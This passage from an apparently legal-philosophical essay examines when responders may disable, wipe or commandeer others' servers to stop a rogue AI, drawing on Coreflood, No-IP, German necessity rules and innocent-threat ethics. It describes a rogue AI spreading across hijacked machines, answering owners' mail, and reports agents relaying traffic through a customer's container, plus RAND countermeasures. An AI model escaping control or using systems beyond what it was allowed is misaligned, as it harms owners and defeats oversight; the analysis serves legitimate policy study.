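A manufacturer with update access can do more, because an owner who leaves automatic updates on has agreed to let it change the machine to keep it working and secure. That permission covers an update that closes the security hole and removes the intruder. It is hard to argue that it also covers an update that stops the device from working, unless the owner agreed to that in plain words.

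Samsung ran into this limit in December 2016, when it announced an update that would stop its recalled Galaxy Note 7 phones from charging because their batteries could catch fire. Verizon at first refused to distribute the update, saying that some customers had no other phone for emergencies. The phones mainly endangered their owners, and Samsung had offered those owners refunds or replacements. A manufacturer that disabled home servers to protect strangers would have a weaker claim to its customers' consent.

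### Asking thousands of owners

In 2011, the FBI sought owners' express consent on a large scale while trying to disable Coreflood, a program that recorded keystrokes and private communications on Windows computers so that criminals could steal money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, investigators believed Coreflood had operated for nearly a decade and infected more than two million computers.

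In April the government seized five servers that sent the botnet its commands, along with 29 domain names that the infected computers used to reach them. The FBI replaced the servers with its own. Whenever an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, the FBI's server replied with a command that stopped the Coreflood malware. When the computer restarted, Coreflood ran and requested instructions again. The owners hadn't agreed to this, so the FBI relied on a court order. The Justice Department said that law enforcement would not look at anything stored on the computers, and that owners it could identify would be told how to opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running.

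The FBI could also have sent Coreflood a command to uninstall itself. The FBI agent Neumiller (2011) swore in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* that this would not affect users' files and that the FBI had tested it successfully. Even so, the FBI planned to remove the malware only for owners who signed a form authorising the deletion. In *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that it was not seeking authorisation for these removals, because written consent "obviates the need" for it.

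Krebs on Security (2011) reported that by June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 identified victims. All of them had consented in writing, and none reported any harm. The number of computers cleaned may be lower, since 19,000 is the number of commands sent.

Two dozen owners is still very few, given that the FBI had directly notified hundreds of victims, including hospitals, universities and banks, and the botnet contained hundreds of thousands of computers. The FBI had only an IP address for most home users, so it had to ask their internet providers to pass on a warning. It told the court that it had been unable to notify every owner. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013) notes the same difficulty in research on computer networks, where getting informed consent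 from everyone affected may be impracticable or even impossible.

The botnet shrank before the FBI started removing the malware with owners' consent. Requests from infected computers fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to fewer than 100,000 on 22 April, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* (2011). The stop commands probably explain only part of this fall, because daily requests fell by nearly 90% in the United States but also by more than 75% abroad, where the FBI sent no such commands. The Justice Department said the likely reasons were that antivirus companies had caught up with malware that could no longer update itself, and that owners who received a warning were disconnecting or cleaning their own machines.

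The stop commands gave owners time to respond. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could investigate and repair the damage without first having to stop an ongoing data loss.

The FBI could wait for owners' signatures because it had already cut Coreflood off from the criminals and could stop it each time it started. A rogue AI may have no outside operator to cut off, and responders can't count on it to obey a stop or uninstall command, so waiting for signatures would give it time to spread. Later botnet operations relied less on signatures. Against the Kelihos botnet, the U.S. Department of Justice sought a search warrant "in an abundance of caution", in case any of its measures amounted to searching or seizing a victim's computer. In some other operations, the FBI removed malware without notifying owners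 first.

### Acting for an owner who can't be asked

A responder who can't reach the owner in time may have good reason to think the owner would agree. Many legal systems have rules for this, which descend from the Roman doctrine of *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs. In a standard example, a pipe bursts while the owner of a house is abroad, and a neighbour calls a plumber. Under these rules, the neighbour's help is legitimate even without permission, and he can recover the plumber's bill from the owner. English and American courts have been much more reluctant to make people pay for help they didn't request.

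Under the German Civil Code (section 677 onward), the intervener must act as the owner's interests require, taking into account the owner's actual or presumed wishes. He must tell the owner as soon as he can and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for the owner's decision. He can claim his expenses if taking on the task was in the owner's interest and in line with those wishes. If he acts to avert an imminent danger to the owner, he is liable only for intentional harm and gross negligence.

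Book V of the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code that European legal scholars published in 2009, has similar rules under the name "benevolent intervention". The intervener must act mainly to benefit the owner and must have a reasonable ground for acting. He lacks that ground if he passed up a reasonable chance to find out what the owner wanted, or if he knew or should have known that the owner was against the intervention. A responder who has the owner's telephone number must therefore try calling if there is time.

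Doctors rely on much the same reasoning when they treat an unconscious patient. The patient hasn't agreed to the operation, but nearly everyone in that position wants to live, and waiting for consent could be fatal. This reasoning wouldn't let the surgeon take one of the patient's kidneys for a stranger, because only some people would agree to that and the surgeon can't presume that this patient is one of them.

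Deleting a rogue AI from the family's server is more like the operation, since almost no family would want an intruder there. The doctrine may still apply if the responder also wants to protect other people. In 1963 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a fire brigade recover its costs from the national railway after sparks from a locomotive started a fire, even though the brigade was also doing its own public duty. The model code is stricter and requires the responder's main aim to be benefiting the owner.

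Wiping the disk to protect strangers is more like taking the kidney, because the family bears the loss and other people get most of the benefit. It fits poorly under benevolent intervention, whose rule on expenses would let the responder charge the family for the work of erasing their photographs.

It is reasonable to object that owners often wipe their own machines, but they know what is on them, and an outside responder usually doesn't. According to Dittrich, some owners thank him for his call, take the system offline at once, erase the disk and reinstall everything. If an owner has good backups, a wipe may be the most reliable way to remove an intruder, and a responder who knew about the backups could plausibly presume consent.

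Whether a responder can presume the owner's consent to a shutdown depends on what the machine does. Most families would accept a night without their server to stop it attacking people, so a responder could fairly presume their consent. Presuming consent would be reckless if the machine might be helping to control somebody's insulin. Even when the presumption is sound, the owner hasn't waived any rights. Presumed consent gives the responder a justification for the intrusion, and the owner can approve it afterwards.

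### The owner who says no

If the responder reaches the owner in time and explains what is running on the server, but the owner refuses to let anyone touch it, the responder can no longer presume consent, however sensible agreement would be. Under the German code, an intervener who should have realised that the owner objected is liable for the damage the intervention causes, even if he acted carefully. Courts have applied a similar rule to patients. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario appeal court upheld an award of $20,000 against a doctor who gave blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness carrying a card that refused transfusions, although the treatment may well have saved her life.

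A cloud customer's refusal has less effect than a home server owner's. Unlike the home server owner, the cloud customer has already agreed to suspension, and the provider owns the hardware. A customer who changes their mind can leave but can't insist on keeping an attacking server online.

The responder should check that a refusal comes from the owner. Dittrich found that a handful of the people he called were helping the intruder, or were the intruder. He also knew of cases where an organisation circulated his warning by email while the intruders were reading its mail. A rogue AI with access to the owner's mailbox could read a request for consent, and perhaps answer it.

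An owner can have good reasons for a genuine refusal. She may want to unplug the server herself, which would stop the AI just as well, or have her technician copy the disk first. She may not believe a stranger who phones to say her computer is attacking people. Or the server may run something she can't switch off before morning without hurting somebody. An owner who refuses only for convenience is no longer an innocent third party, but she still hasn't consented to the shutdown.

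Both codes make a narrow exception for duties. Under section 679 of the German code, the owner's contrary wish doesn't count if, without the intervention, she would fail to perform on time a duty that serves the public interest. The model code has a similar rule for urgent duties of overriding public interest. A responder could argue that an owner who knows about the attacks has a duty to stop her machine from taking part in them. Shutting the server down would then perform that duty for her, but wiping it would go further than the duty required if a shutdown was enough.

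The Justice Department could respect an owner's refusal in the Coreflood case with little harm to anyone else. An owner who opted out would have kept a program that recorded her keystrokes, but the seizures kept the criminals from collecting them. When the machine holds a rogue AI that is attacking other people, her refusal harms them. A responder who shuts it down anyway has to justify the act as necessary because of the danger to those people.

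## Machines that are the source of danger and machines that are not

How much damage a danger can justify depends partly on where the danger comes from. Suppose a stranger's dog attacks a child. Her father could kick the dog and break its leg, or drive it off with a slat torn from somebody's garden fence. Either way, he damages someone's property to protect the child. But the dog is the source of the danger, while the fence just happens to be nearby, and most people would expect him to pay for the fence but not for the dog's treatment.

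A hijacked server that is attacking a hospital's network is like the dog, and a clean server that a responder takes over because it is well placed to block the attack is like the fence. Lawyers call it defensive necessity when someone damages the source of the danger, and aggressive necessity when someone damages or uses something that isn't the source. "Aggressive" refers to the intrusion on an uninvolved owner and doesn't imply bad intentions.

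### The German rules

The German Civil Code has separate rules for things that are the source of a danger and things that are not. Section 228 lets a person damage or destroy another person's thing to ward off a danger "threatened by the thing", in the English wording of LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*. Section 904 covers other things that someone might need to damage or use in an emergency.

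| | Section 228 | Section 904 |
|---|---|---|
| Which things | The thing that the danger comes from | A thing that is not the source of the danger |
| Permitted acts | Damaging or destroying it | Any interference, including using it |
| Danger | A threatened danger | A present danger |
| Necessity | The act must be necessary to avert the danger | The act must be necessary to avert the danger |
| Proportion | The damage must not be out of proportion to the danger | The threatened harm must be disproportionately greater than the owner's loss |
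| Who pays | The owner bears the loss, unless the person who acted was to blame for the danger | The owner can claim compensation |

Section 228 allows the owner's loss to be larger than the harm that the act prevents, as long as it isn't out of proportion, while section 904 requires the harm prevented to be much larger than the owner's loss. The code gives no figures, but suppose that "out of proportion" means more than three times as large, and that section 904 requires the harm prevented to be at least three times the owner's loss. To prevent €30,000 of damage, a responder could then do up to €90,000 of damage to a hijacked server, but only €10,000 to a clean one.

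German law ranks life and health above property, so either section 228 or section 904 could let a responder destroy a server to save a life. The choice between the sections matters most when the AI is threatening other people's property. A responder who destroys a €5,000 server to save another of the same value has a defence under section 228 but not under section 904.

Section 228 can leave even an innocent owner to bear the loss. If a responder justifiably wipes a family's hijacked server, the family isn't compensated, even though it did nothing wrong. One defense of this rule is that the people under attack did nothing wrong either, and the attack is coming from the family's server. The exception for responders who are to blame for the danger would matter a good deal with a rogue AI. A developer that negligently let its model escape and then wiped the family's server to stop it would have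 to pay for the damage.

Either section is also hard to apply to the cloud, because the code defines a "thing" as a physical object, which includes a server but not a file. The family could argue that wiping its disk damages the disk, but a cloud customer doesn't own a disk. To protect the customer in the same way, a court would have to extend these sections by analogy.

American tort law makes a similar division without such explicit tests of proportion. Courts have long allowed farmers to kill a dog that is attacking their sheep, without paying its owner, if killing it is reasonably necessary. Section 263 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, allows people to damage movable property that is not the source of the danger if the damage is reasonable and necessary to prevent serious harm. But they have to pay for the damage if they do it for their own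 or a third party's benefit.

### The machine and the AI running on it

One could object that a hijacked server isn't really like the dog, because the danger comes from the AI and the server is only where the AI is running. The World Economic Forum's *Is it wrong for victims of cyber crime to hack back* (2016) raises the same worry about hijacked computers that flood a victim with traffic, asking whether a victim who knocks them out is attacking "innocent" computers. Himma (2004), in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, sees an ethical problem even in tracing an attack, because this usually involves trespassing on innocent owners' machines.

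A thing can be the source of a danger that somebody else started. If a vandal releases the brake on a parked lorry, the lorry endangers the people at the bottom of the hill. Likewise, the server is a source of danger even though its owner is innocent, because the AI runs on the server's processors and attacks through its network connection.

The objection has some force against heavy measures. Nobody can separate a rolling lorry from its momentum, but a responder can sometimes delete an AI and leave the server working. When that is possible, damaging the rest of the server is unnecessary.

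### When the threat is a person

Moral philosophers have mostly argued about this distinction in cases where the innocent party is a person and the defender has to kill them. In Nozick's example, somebody throws a man down a well at you while you are at the bottom with a ray gun. If you don't shoot him, he will land on you and survive, and you will die. Nozick calls him an innocent threat, because he is part of what endangers you but didn't choose to be. An innocent shield threatens nobody but is in the way of the defence, like a person an aggressor has strapped to the front of a tank. *Refuting Otsuka's MET* (Smith 2023) quotes the philosopher Michael Otsuka's definition of a bystander as someone who neither endangers your life nor is responsible for whatever does.

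Nozick thought that innocent threats needed different principles from other innocent people, but he didn't work the principles out. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, did. In her version, a villain pushes a very heavy man off a cliff above the deck where you are sunbathing. You can save yourself only by shifting your awning, which will deflect him to his death on the road below. Thomson thinks you may do it, for these reasons:

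1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. He will kill you unless you kill him.
3. If he kills you, he will violate your right, even though he is not at fault and is not doing anything except falling.
4. So, in these circumstances, he has no right that you not kill him.

A bystander isn't about to violate anybody's rights, so she keeps her own rights. If a runaway trolley is heading for you, you may not turn it onto a track where it will kill her. Thomson also thinks that, questions of the victim's autonomy aside, a third party may do for the victim whatever the victim may do. This matters for hijacked machines because responders will often be protecting somebody else.

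The weak point is step 3. A falling man has no more control over where he lands than a stone does, and many people find it strange to accuse him of violating a right. *Killing the innocent in self-defense* (Otsuka, 1994) rejected Thomson's conclusion. *Nonresponsible Killers* (McMahan, 2018) restates the argument, which McMahan and Otsuka published independently. It holds that killing a bystander to save one person is normally wrong, and that there is no morally significant difference between a bystander and someone who threatens you but is in no way responsible for doing so, so killing the falling man is normally wrong too. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003) calls this conclusion surprising and counterintuitive, but it is hard to say what the falling man has done to lose his right to life.

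McMahan himself holds that people become liable to defensive force by being morally responsible for a threat, even if they aren't to blame for it. His best-known example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver isn't at fault, but he chose to do something that carries a small risk to others, whereas the falling man chose nothing that led to the danger. McMahan therefore thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence, but that you normally may not kill the falling man.

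### When only property is at stake

Suppose the villain pushes a stranger's piano off the cliff while its owner is asleep at home. You may shift the awning and let the piano smash on the road. Otsuka's argument gives no reason to think otherwise, because it depends on the seriousness of killing a person who still has the right to life.

Thomson's reasoning doesn't transfer to the piano unchanged. She points out that although a piano can kill somebody, it can't violate a right, and it would be odd to accuse its sleeping owner of doing so. Nozick's remark about the knife gives the better reason for smashing the piano, which is that owning a thing doesn't include a right to have it land in somebody's chest. The owner still has her property right, but it doesn't require you to let the piano hit you.

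Denning and Strawser, in *Active Cyber Defense*, use the ethics of war to reach a similar conclusion about computers. They think it may be permissible for a defender to shut down an innocent person's hijacked computer in stopping an attack, because the harm is likely to be temporary, affects property rather than a person, and can be compensated for afterwards. But they warn that computers also run life support and power grids, and they think a shutdown may not be permissible if the defender can't reasonably estimate its effects.

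The dispute between Thomson and Otsuka applies fully when disabling the machine could kill its owner. What the AI is threatening also matters a great deal. Thomson holds that you may not kill even a villain to stop him taking your wallet or hat. So if an AI is using a patient's life-sustaining device to delete somebody's website, a responder may not switch the device off, whether the patient is innocent or guilty.

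Part of the responsibility view still applies when saving you would destroy only property. It gives no reason why the piano's owner, who is no more responsible for the danger than you are, should bear the whole loss. Thomson and Otsuka can agree that you may smash the piano and still disagree about whether you owe her anything. Under Section 228 she would bear the loss, and anyone persuaded by McMahan has grounds to think that unfair.

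### Removing a machine and using one

A responder can damage a machine to remove a problem it presents, or take it over because it is useful. The philosopher Warren Quinn drew this distinction for harm to people. Eliminative harm, in words McMahan quotes, "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". In opportunistic harm, which McMahan calls exploitative, the agent benefits from the victim's presence. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) thought that deliberately involving people in a plan that harms them is especially hard to justify because it presumes they are available for one's purposes.

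A simple test of whether a machine is the source of the danger is to ask whether the responder would be worse off if it vanished. If the responder wants to wipe a server that the AI is running on, the server's disappearance would serve the same purpose. But a responder who needs a clean server to filter traffic would be worse off without it.

| | Removing the machine | Using the machine |
|---|---|---|
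| Hijacked | Wiping a server on which the AI is running | Sending clean-up software to other victims through that server |
| Clean | Switching off a vulnerable server before the AI reaches it | Running the responder's own software on a well-placed server |

Removing a hijacked machine is the easiest of these acts to justify, and using a clean one is the hardest. The other two show that whether a machine is the source of the danger is a separate question from whether the responder uses it. Switching off a vulnerable server is like pulling down a house to make a firebreak, since the responder would be just as well off if the house had never been there. But the house isn't on fire, so the German rule for uninvolved things applies. That rule also covers the clean-up software, because section 228 permits only damaging the dangerous thing, not using it.

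Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction matters even for people. Frowe uses it against Otsuka, arguing that killing a bystander exploits her while killing an innocent threat only eliminates a danger. McMahan replies that killing a bystander need not exploit her. In his example, a man can escape a murderer only by crossing a narrow bridge where a hiker is standing. If he shakes the bridge to tip her off, he isn't using her for anything, but it still seems wrong. Thomson goes further, imagining a railway worker who saves himself from an oncoming train by dragging a colleague out of an alcove, crushing him inside it, or shoving him into the train's path to stop it. Only the last makes use of the colleague, but she thinks all three are equally bad.

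The distinction is weaker still for property, because using somebody's server isn't the same as using the person. The owner of a clean server might much prefer an hour of unauthorised filtering to having a responder destroy the machine. But commandeering the server may draw the AI's attention to a machine it had ignored, and other victims or a foreign government may trace the responder's actions back to the owner.

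### A dormant copy

Suppose a responder finds the AI's complete weights on a university's storage server, but nothing is running them. Whether the server is a source of danger depends on what could start the copy. If the AI has set a timer and the server can run the model, the server can be a source of danger before the copy starts, because section 228 doesn't require the attack to have begun. Many storage servers have no graphics processors and couldn't run the model. If another copy would have to fetch the files, the server only stores something that copy could use, like a drawer where a burglar has left a stolen key.

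Thomson's argument assumes that the falling man will certainly kill you, and she leaves open what to do when the harm is only probable. The harm from a dormant copy is usually only probable. The responder also has time to call the university, whose staff can delete the files, so wiping the whole server without calling first would be hard to describe as necessary.

### A relay

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents relayed traffic through a Modal customer's container, while the models ran elsewhere. A relay like this is not the source of the harmful traffic, but the traffic reaches its targets through it, so disabling it protects them.

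A relay is therefore a source of danger, though usually a minor one. Shutting it down stops only the attacks that pass through it, and an AI that has lost one relay can look for another, so the benefit may last only a few minutes. Even section 228 requires weighing the owner's loss against the danger. A danger this small justifies blocking the hostile traffic or deleting the forwarding software, but hardly justifies erasing the customer's files. Much greater damage would be justified if the relay carried the AI's only link to a machine controlling a hospital's ventilators.

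### A shared host

A cloud provider may run ten customers' virtual servers on one physical machine. If the AI has taken over one of them, the provider can suspend that server and leave the other nine running. An outsider who can only cut the power would have to stop all ten.

The other nine customers are like innocent shields. McMahan describes a case where a man can stop a murderer only with a bullet that will pass through the murderer and kill somebody standing behind him. Like the person behind the murderer, the nine customers contribute nothing to the attack, and the responder would be glad if they weren't there. They would lose an afternoon's business rather than their lives, so it takes much less to justify the power cut than the shooting, but the responder still has to count their losses as those of uninvolved people.

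Cutting the power may therefore have to meet two standards. The loss to the provider, whose hardware is sending out the attacks, counts under the lenient test for dangerous things. The nine customers' combined losses count under the strict test, so the attack prevented has to threaten far more harm than they will suffer. If the customers are small shops, their losses might not add up to much, but a single clinic that keeps its appointments and prescriptions on the hardware could make the total too great to justify the power cut. The responder seldom knows who the other customers are, but the provider does, which is a strong practical reason to ask the provider to act.

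### A careless owner

Many owners never change their device's default password. An expert quoted in Computerwoche's *Does 'stand your cyberground' stand a chance?* argues that most owners of hijacked computers seem to have been negligent in not preventing the hijacking, and are therefore at least partly responsible for the attack.

An owner's carelessness doesn't change what a hijacked machine is doing. A hijacked camera with a default password can send the same attack as one with a twenty-character password, and a responder may take the same steps against either if lives depend on it. Thomson thinks an aggressor's fault makes no difference when the victim could lose their life, or when they could lose only a hat. She allows that fault may matter in between, such as when the victim might lose a foot. Attacks on servers and bank accounts mostly fall in a similar middle range, so an owner's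 carelessness could decide a close case. If a responder can stop an attack by shutting down either of two machines, and the options are otherwise equal, it is fairer to shut down the one whose owner ignored three warnings.

Carelessness matters more on the responsibility view. An owner who connects a camera to the internet has chosen to do something that carries some risk to others, much as McMahan's driver has, and leaving the password unchanged increases the risk. Liability more plausibly requires that the owner could have foreseen the danger and easily avoided it, because if going online were enough, nearly every owner would be partly liable and the view would no longer distinguish among them. An IT department that leaves a default password on a server meets that condition, but a pensioner whose router arrived with the password printed underneath, and no instruction to change it, arguably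 doesn't.

A responder can't infer from a hijacking that the owner was careless, because an AI that finds new weaknesses can break into machines whose owners installed every update. If an owner is partly responsible for an attack, that justifies making them accept some loss, such as a week without a hijacked camera, but it doesn't justify acting against everything on the owner's network.

### Measures that reach clean machines

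A responder who doesn't know which machines the AI is on might consider measures that affect all of them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three such measures. It assumes that an AI is spreading around the world and threatens to cause a catastrophe for humanity or endanger the survival of the US government. It looks for measures that the United States might take quickly and alone, and leaves out more local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

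The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that using the pulse may not be viable.

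The pulse would also be poorly targeted. Buildings weaken it, and metal siding without windows cuts it to about a tenth of its strength. Large computing facilities may therefore suffer less damage than the power lines outside, whose long cables pick up more of the energy. The pulse could leave the AI's servers intact while cutting off electricity to millions of people whose computers the AI had never taken over.

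Vermeer's second option is to shut down the internet, which he thinks a government might attempt in three ways:

- Stop the large network operators from exchanging the routes along which data travels. The United States would need control of nearly all of these operators at once, and many are abroad.
- Disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which have their headquarters in US territory. Most name lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
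- Physically disconnect the exchange points and undersea cables. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible, though disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

Any of these would disrupt payments, public safety and much else, and none would remove the AI from the machines it was already on. People would then have to find and clean those machines without the internet to coordinate the work.

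The last option is to send out other AI systems. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but they are speculative. A hunter that people can reliably control may be too constrained to beat an AI that nobody controls, and one they can't reliably control could become a second rogue AI.

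These tools would interfere with owners' property in different ways. A hunter that deletes the rogue AI from a hijacked server removes a danger from its source. If the hunter copies itself onto a clean server to work from there, it uses an uninvolved owner's property. Vermin that fill a clean server so the rogue AI can't use it are closer to a firebreak, but the owner would lose the use of the server just as if the AI had taken it.

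Most of the people harmed by a pulse or an internet shutdown would not own a hijacked machine, so a responder would need the strict justification for harming uninvolved property. If humanity's survival were at stake, the harm prevented could easily be large enough. But Vermeer's findings suggest that these measures might not prevent it, and a measure that probably won't stop the AI can't be justified as if it would prevent the whole catastrophe. If the measure would also cut the power to people on ventilators, a justification for harming property is not enough.

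A much smaller operation in 2014 showed how easily a response aimed at a specific target can harm uninvolved owners. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft had persuaded a Nevada court to give it control of domains belonging to No-IP so that it could disrupt a malware network that investigators thought had caused more than 7.4 million infections of Windows computers. No-IP gives each customer a fixed internet name that keeps pointing to the right machine when the machine's numerical address changes. Criminals used these names to control their malware, but other customers used them to reach their own websites and devices.

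Microsoft took over 23 domains on 30 June. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable. Microsoft hadn't intended this. It couldn't restore service to the innocent customers, so it began returning the domains after two days. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reported that the last users were back online after nearly a week.

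The names that the criminals controlled were part of the danger. No-IP's other customers were in the same position as the nine on the shared host, except that there were far more of them and their own machines worked throughout. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, acknowledged that the botnets went down and that the internet was better for it. But Microsoft had not warned No-IP, so No-IP had no chance to shut off the criminals' names and leave everyone else's working. In the settlement, Microsoft accepted that No-IP's parent company had not been knowingly involved with the names used for malware.

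## The necessity defence and its conditions

A responder who damages a hijacked machine without its owner's permission has to show that the damage was necessary, even if the machine is the source of the danger. American lawyers call this defence necessity and divide it into two forms. Public necessity covers acts that avert a disaster to the community, while private necessity covers acts that protect particular people or their property. Cohan (2007), in *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*, notes that private citizens as well as officials can rely on public necessity.

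### A dock in a storm and a house in a fire

In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), Ploof alleged that a storm caught him, his wife and their two children in a sloop on Lake Champlain in November 1904. He alleged that he tied up at a private dock, that the dock owner's servant untied the boat, and that the storm then drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. The Supreme Court of Vermont held that these allegations, if proved, would amount to a claim, because necessity can justify entering land and interfering with movable property, and it applies "with special force to the preservation of human life".

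If Ploof was entitled to use the dock, its owner was not entitled to push him off. Lewis & Clark Law School's student summary, *Necessity*, gives this as a general consequence of both forms of the defence. An owner who keeps reconnecting her server while a responder is trying to stop an attack from it is in much the same position as the servant who untied Ploof's boat.

The best-known case of public necessity arose from a fire in San Francisco on 24 December 1849. John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, had a house blown up with gunpowder to stop the flames. The owners, who had been carrying out their goods and could have saved more, won $7,500 at trial. The California Supreme Court reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), holding that a person who destroys a house in good faith and "under apparent necessity" to stop a fire is not personally liable. The court reasoned that one stubborn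 owner could otherwise let a whole city burn.

In *Surocco*, the fire reached the site within minutes, so the house would have been lost anyway. Few hijacked servers are certain to be lost, so *Surocco* supports wiping a disk less strongly than it first appears to. Geary ordered another building blown up in the same fire, and according to the California Supreme Court's *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), that building was not certain to burn. The city still didn't have to pay for it, as the court recalled a year later in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*. But the owner had sued the city, so *Dunbar* doesn't settle whether Geary himself would have been liable.

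The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* turns such cases into general rules for movable property, which includes servers. Section 262 protects an act that is, or is reasonably believed to be, "necessary for the purpose of avoiding a public ...". Section 263, on private necessity, has weaker legal support. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, points out that the first edition, in 1934, allowed people to damage movable property only to save life or prevent serious injury. The second edition added the saving of property, although its drafters admitted there was "scarcely any authority" for the section.

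Christie thinks this was a mistake and that private people may destroy someone else's property to save a life, but not to save their own property. This view would rule out damaging a clean server to protect a company's data. It might not rule out damaging a hijacked one, because Christie treats destroying a runaway barge that had lodged in a bridge as a type of self-defence.

These cases and rules suggest five conditions for disabling a machine:

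1. There is a serious and imminent danger.
2. The responder reasonably believes that the danger exists and that the act is needed.
3. The act is likely to avert the danger.
4. Nothing less harmful would do.
5. The damage is proportionate to the danger.

Courts seldom list the likelihood of success separately, but an act that won't avert a danger can hardly be necessary for averting it.

### How close the danger must be

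In 1844 the mayor of Macon, Georgia, had a building blown up to stop a fire. The owners said the flames were still about an hour away, which would have given them time to save their goods. According to Cohan, the Georgia court sent the case back so that a jury could consider what the goods were worth. The judges in *Surocco* refused compensation for goods, reasoning that waiting for owners to remove them would too often make the demolition useless. The time available helps reconcile these decisions, since Macon apparently had an hour to spare while San Francisco had only minutes.

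If a rogue AI is already shutting down a hospital's network from a family's server, the responder has no time to spare. If it is only preparing to copy itself, the responder may have half an hour, enough time to phone the family and let them save their photographs. A danger can be imminent before the attack starts if the responder will have no later chance to stop it, which isn't the case with a dormant copy set to start next month.

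The danger also has to be serious. An AI that uses a server to send a few advertisements is a nuisance, and blocking the messages is enough.

### What the responder has to know

Responders will sometimes turn out to have acted needlessly. In the English case *Cope v. Sharpe* (1912), which Cohan describes at length, a gamekeeper lit a backfire on another man's land to keep a heath fire from spreading. The backfire did some damage, and it proved unnecessary because the about fifty men fighting the main fire soon put it out. The appeal judges still accepted the defence because the danger had been real and the gamekeeper had done what a reasonable man would do to meet it.

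By the same reasoning, a responder who shuts down an attacking server does nothing wrong if the AI, unknown to anybody, was about to leave it. A responder who wipes an ordinary company server because it was transferring a large model is much harder to defend. *Cope* doesn't help, since there was no danger on that server. The *Restatement* would protect the responder only if they reasonably believed the server was dangerous, and a large transfer alone is weak evidence of that.

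Older law was harsher on private citizens. In *American Print Works v Lawrence*, a New Jersey case from 1847, the judge wrote that a citizen who destroyed a building to stop a fire risked having to pay for an error of judgement. Officers whom a statute had named for the task ran no such risk, because the statute made their judgement conclusive. A harsh rule discourages both reckless and sensible people from destroying buildings to stop fires.

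The California Supreme Court left the decision to the person at the scene, because an owner's judgement is "clouded by interest", but required that the necessity be "clearly shown" afterwards. A responder's judgement can be clouded too, since a company under attack badly wants the attack to stop and loses nothing when somebody else's disk is erased. Responders therefore have good reason to record, before acting, what the machine was doing and why gentler measures wouldn't have been enough.

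### Whether the measure will work

A responder who wipes one server can claim only the benefit of stopping attacks from that server, unless someone is also dealing with the AI's other copies.

Sometimes a measure only shifts the harm to someone else. In *Newcomb v. Tisdale*, an 1881 California case, landowners had cut a levee on the Sacramento River and flooded other people's grain. They said they had done it to save life and property, and the majority thought a jury should hear their plea of necessity. A dissenting judge objected that they had merely moved the flood from one group of owners to another. Disabling a relay can also shift the harm if the AI hijacks somebody else's machine to replace it.

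### Whether something gentler would do

The dock owner in *Ploof* argued that the family hadn't ruled out tying up to something else, such as a tree or a rock. The Supreme Court of Vermont replied that the family's claim that they were compelled to use the dock already covered this, and left the details for the trial. A responder likewise doesn't have to try every alternative while an attack is under way, but should be able to explain later why blocking or deletion wouldn't have worked.

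A case about a contaminated car closely resembles the choice between deleting an AI and wiping the disk. In 1981 a fire in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, contaminated a car in the basement with toxic chemicals. State officials took the car, tried to clean it and eventually disposed of it. In *Barton-Barnes, Inc. v. State* (1992), the Appellate Division of the New York Supreme Court said that when a thing has itself become dangerous, officials ordinarily don't have to try to clean it before destroying it. But once they have started cleaning it in order to return it, they must show that they made reasonable efforts. The state lost because it could show only that somebody had once used a household cleaner.

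A responder who deletes the AI, finds traces left and then wipes the disk would have to show that the deletion was a proper attempt. A responder who wiped the disk straight away might have less to prove, which gives cautious people a reason not to try the gentler measure. This is a bad moral rule, though it may be tolerable as a rule about evidence. A family with photographs on the disk loses them in both cases, and neither wipe was necessary if a competent deletion would have been enough.

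Necessity also limits what a responder may do once inside the machine. In *Case v. Montana* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered police who enter a home without a warrant to help someone in an emergency. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Restatement* reports the court's view that such an entry doesn't permit a search beyond what the emergency and the officers' safety require. Justice Gorsuch traced the power to enter to the common law on private citizens. Howe (2026), in *Court finds police properly entered man's home despite absence of a warrant*, quotes him as saying that officers generally have "the same legal privileges as private citizens". By the same reasoning, a responder who enters a server to delete an AI has no right to read the owner's unrelated files, such as tax papers.

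### How much damage is too much

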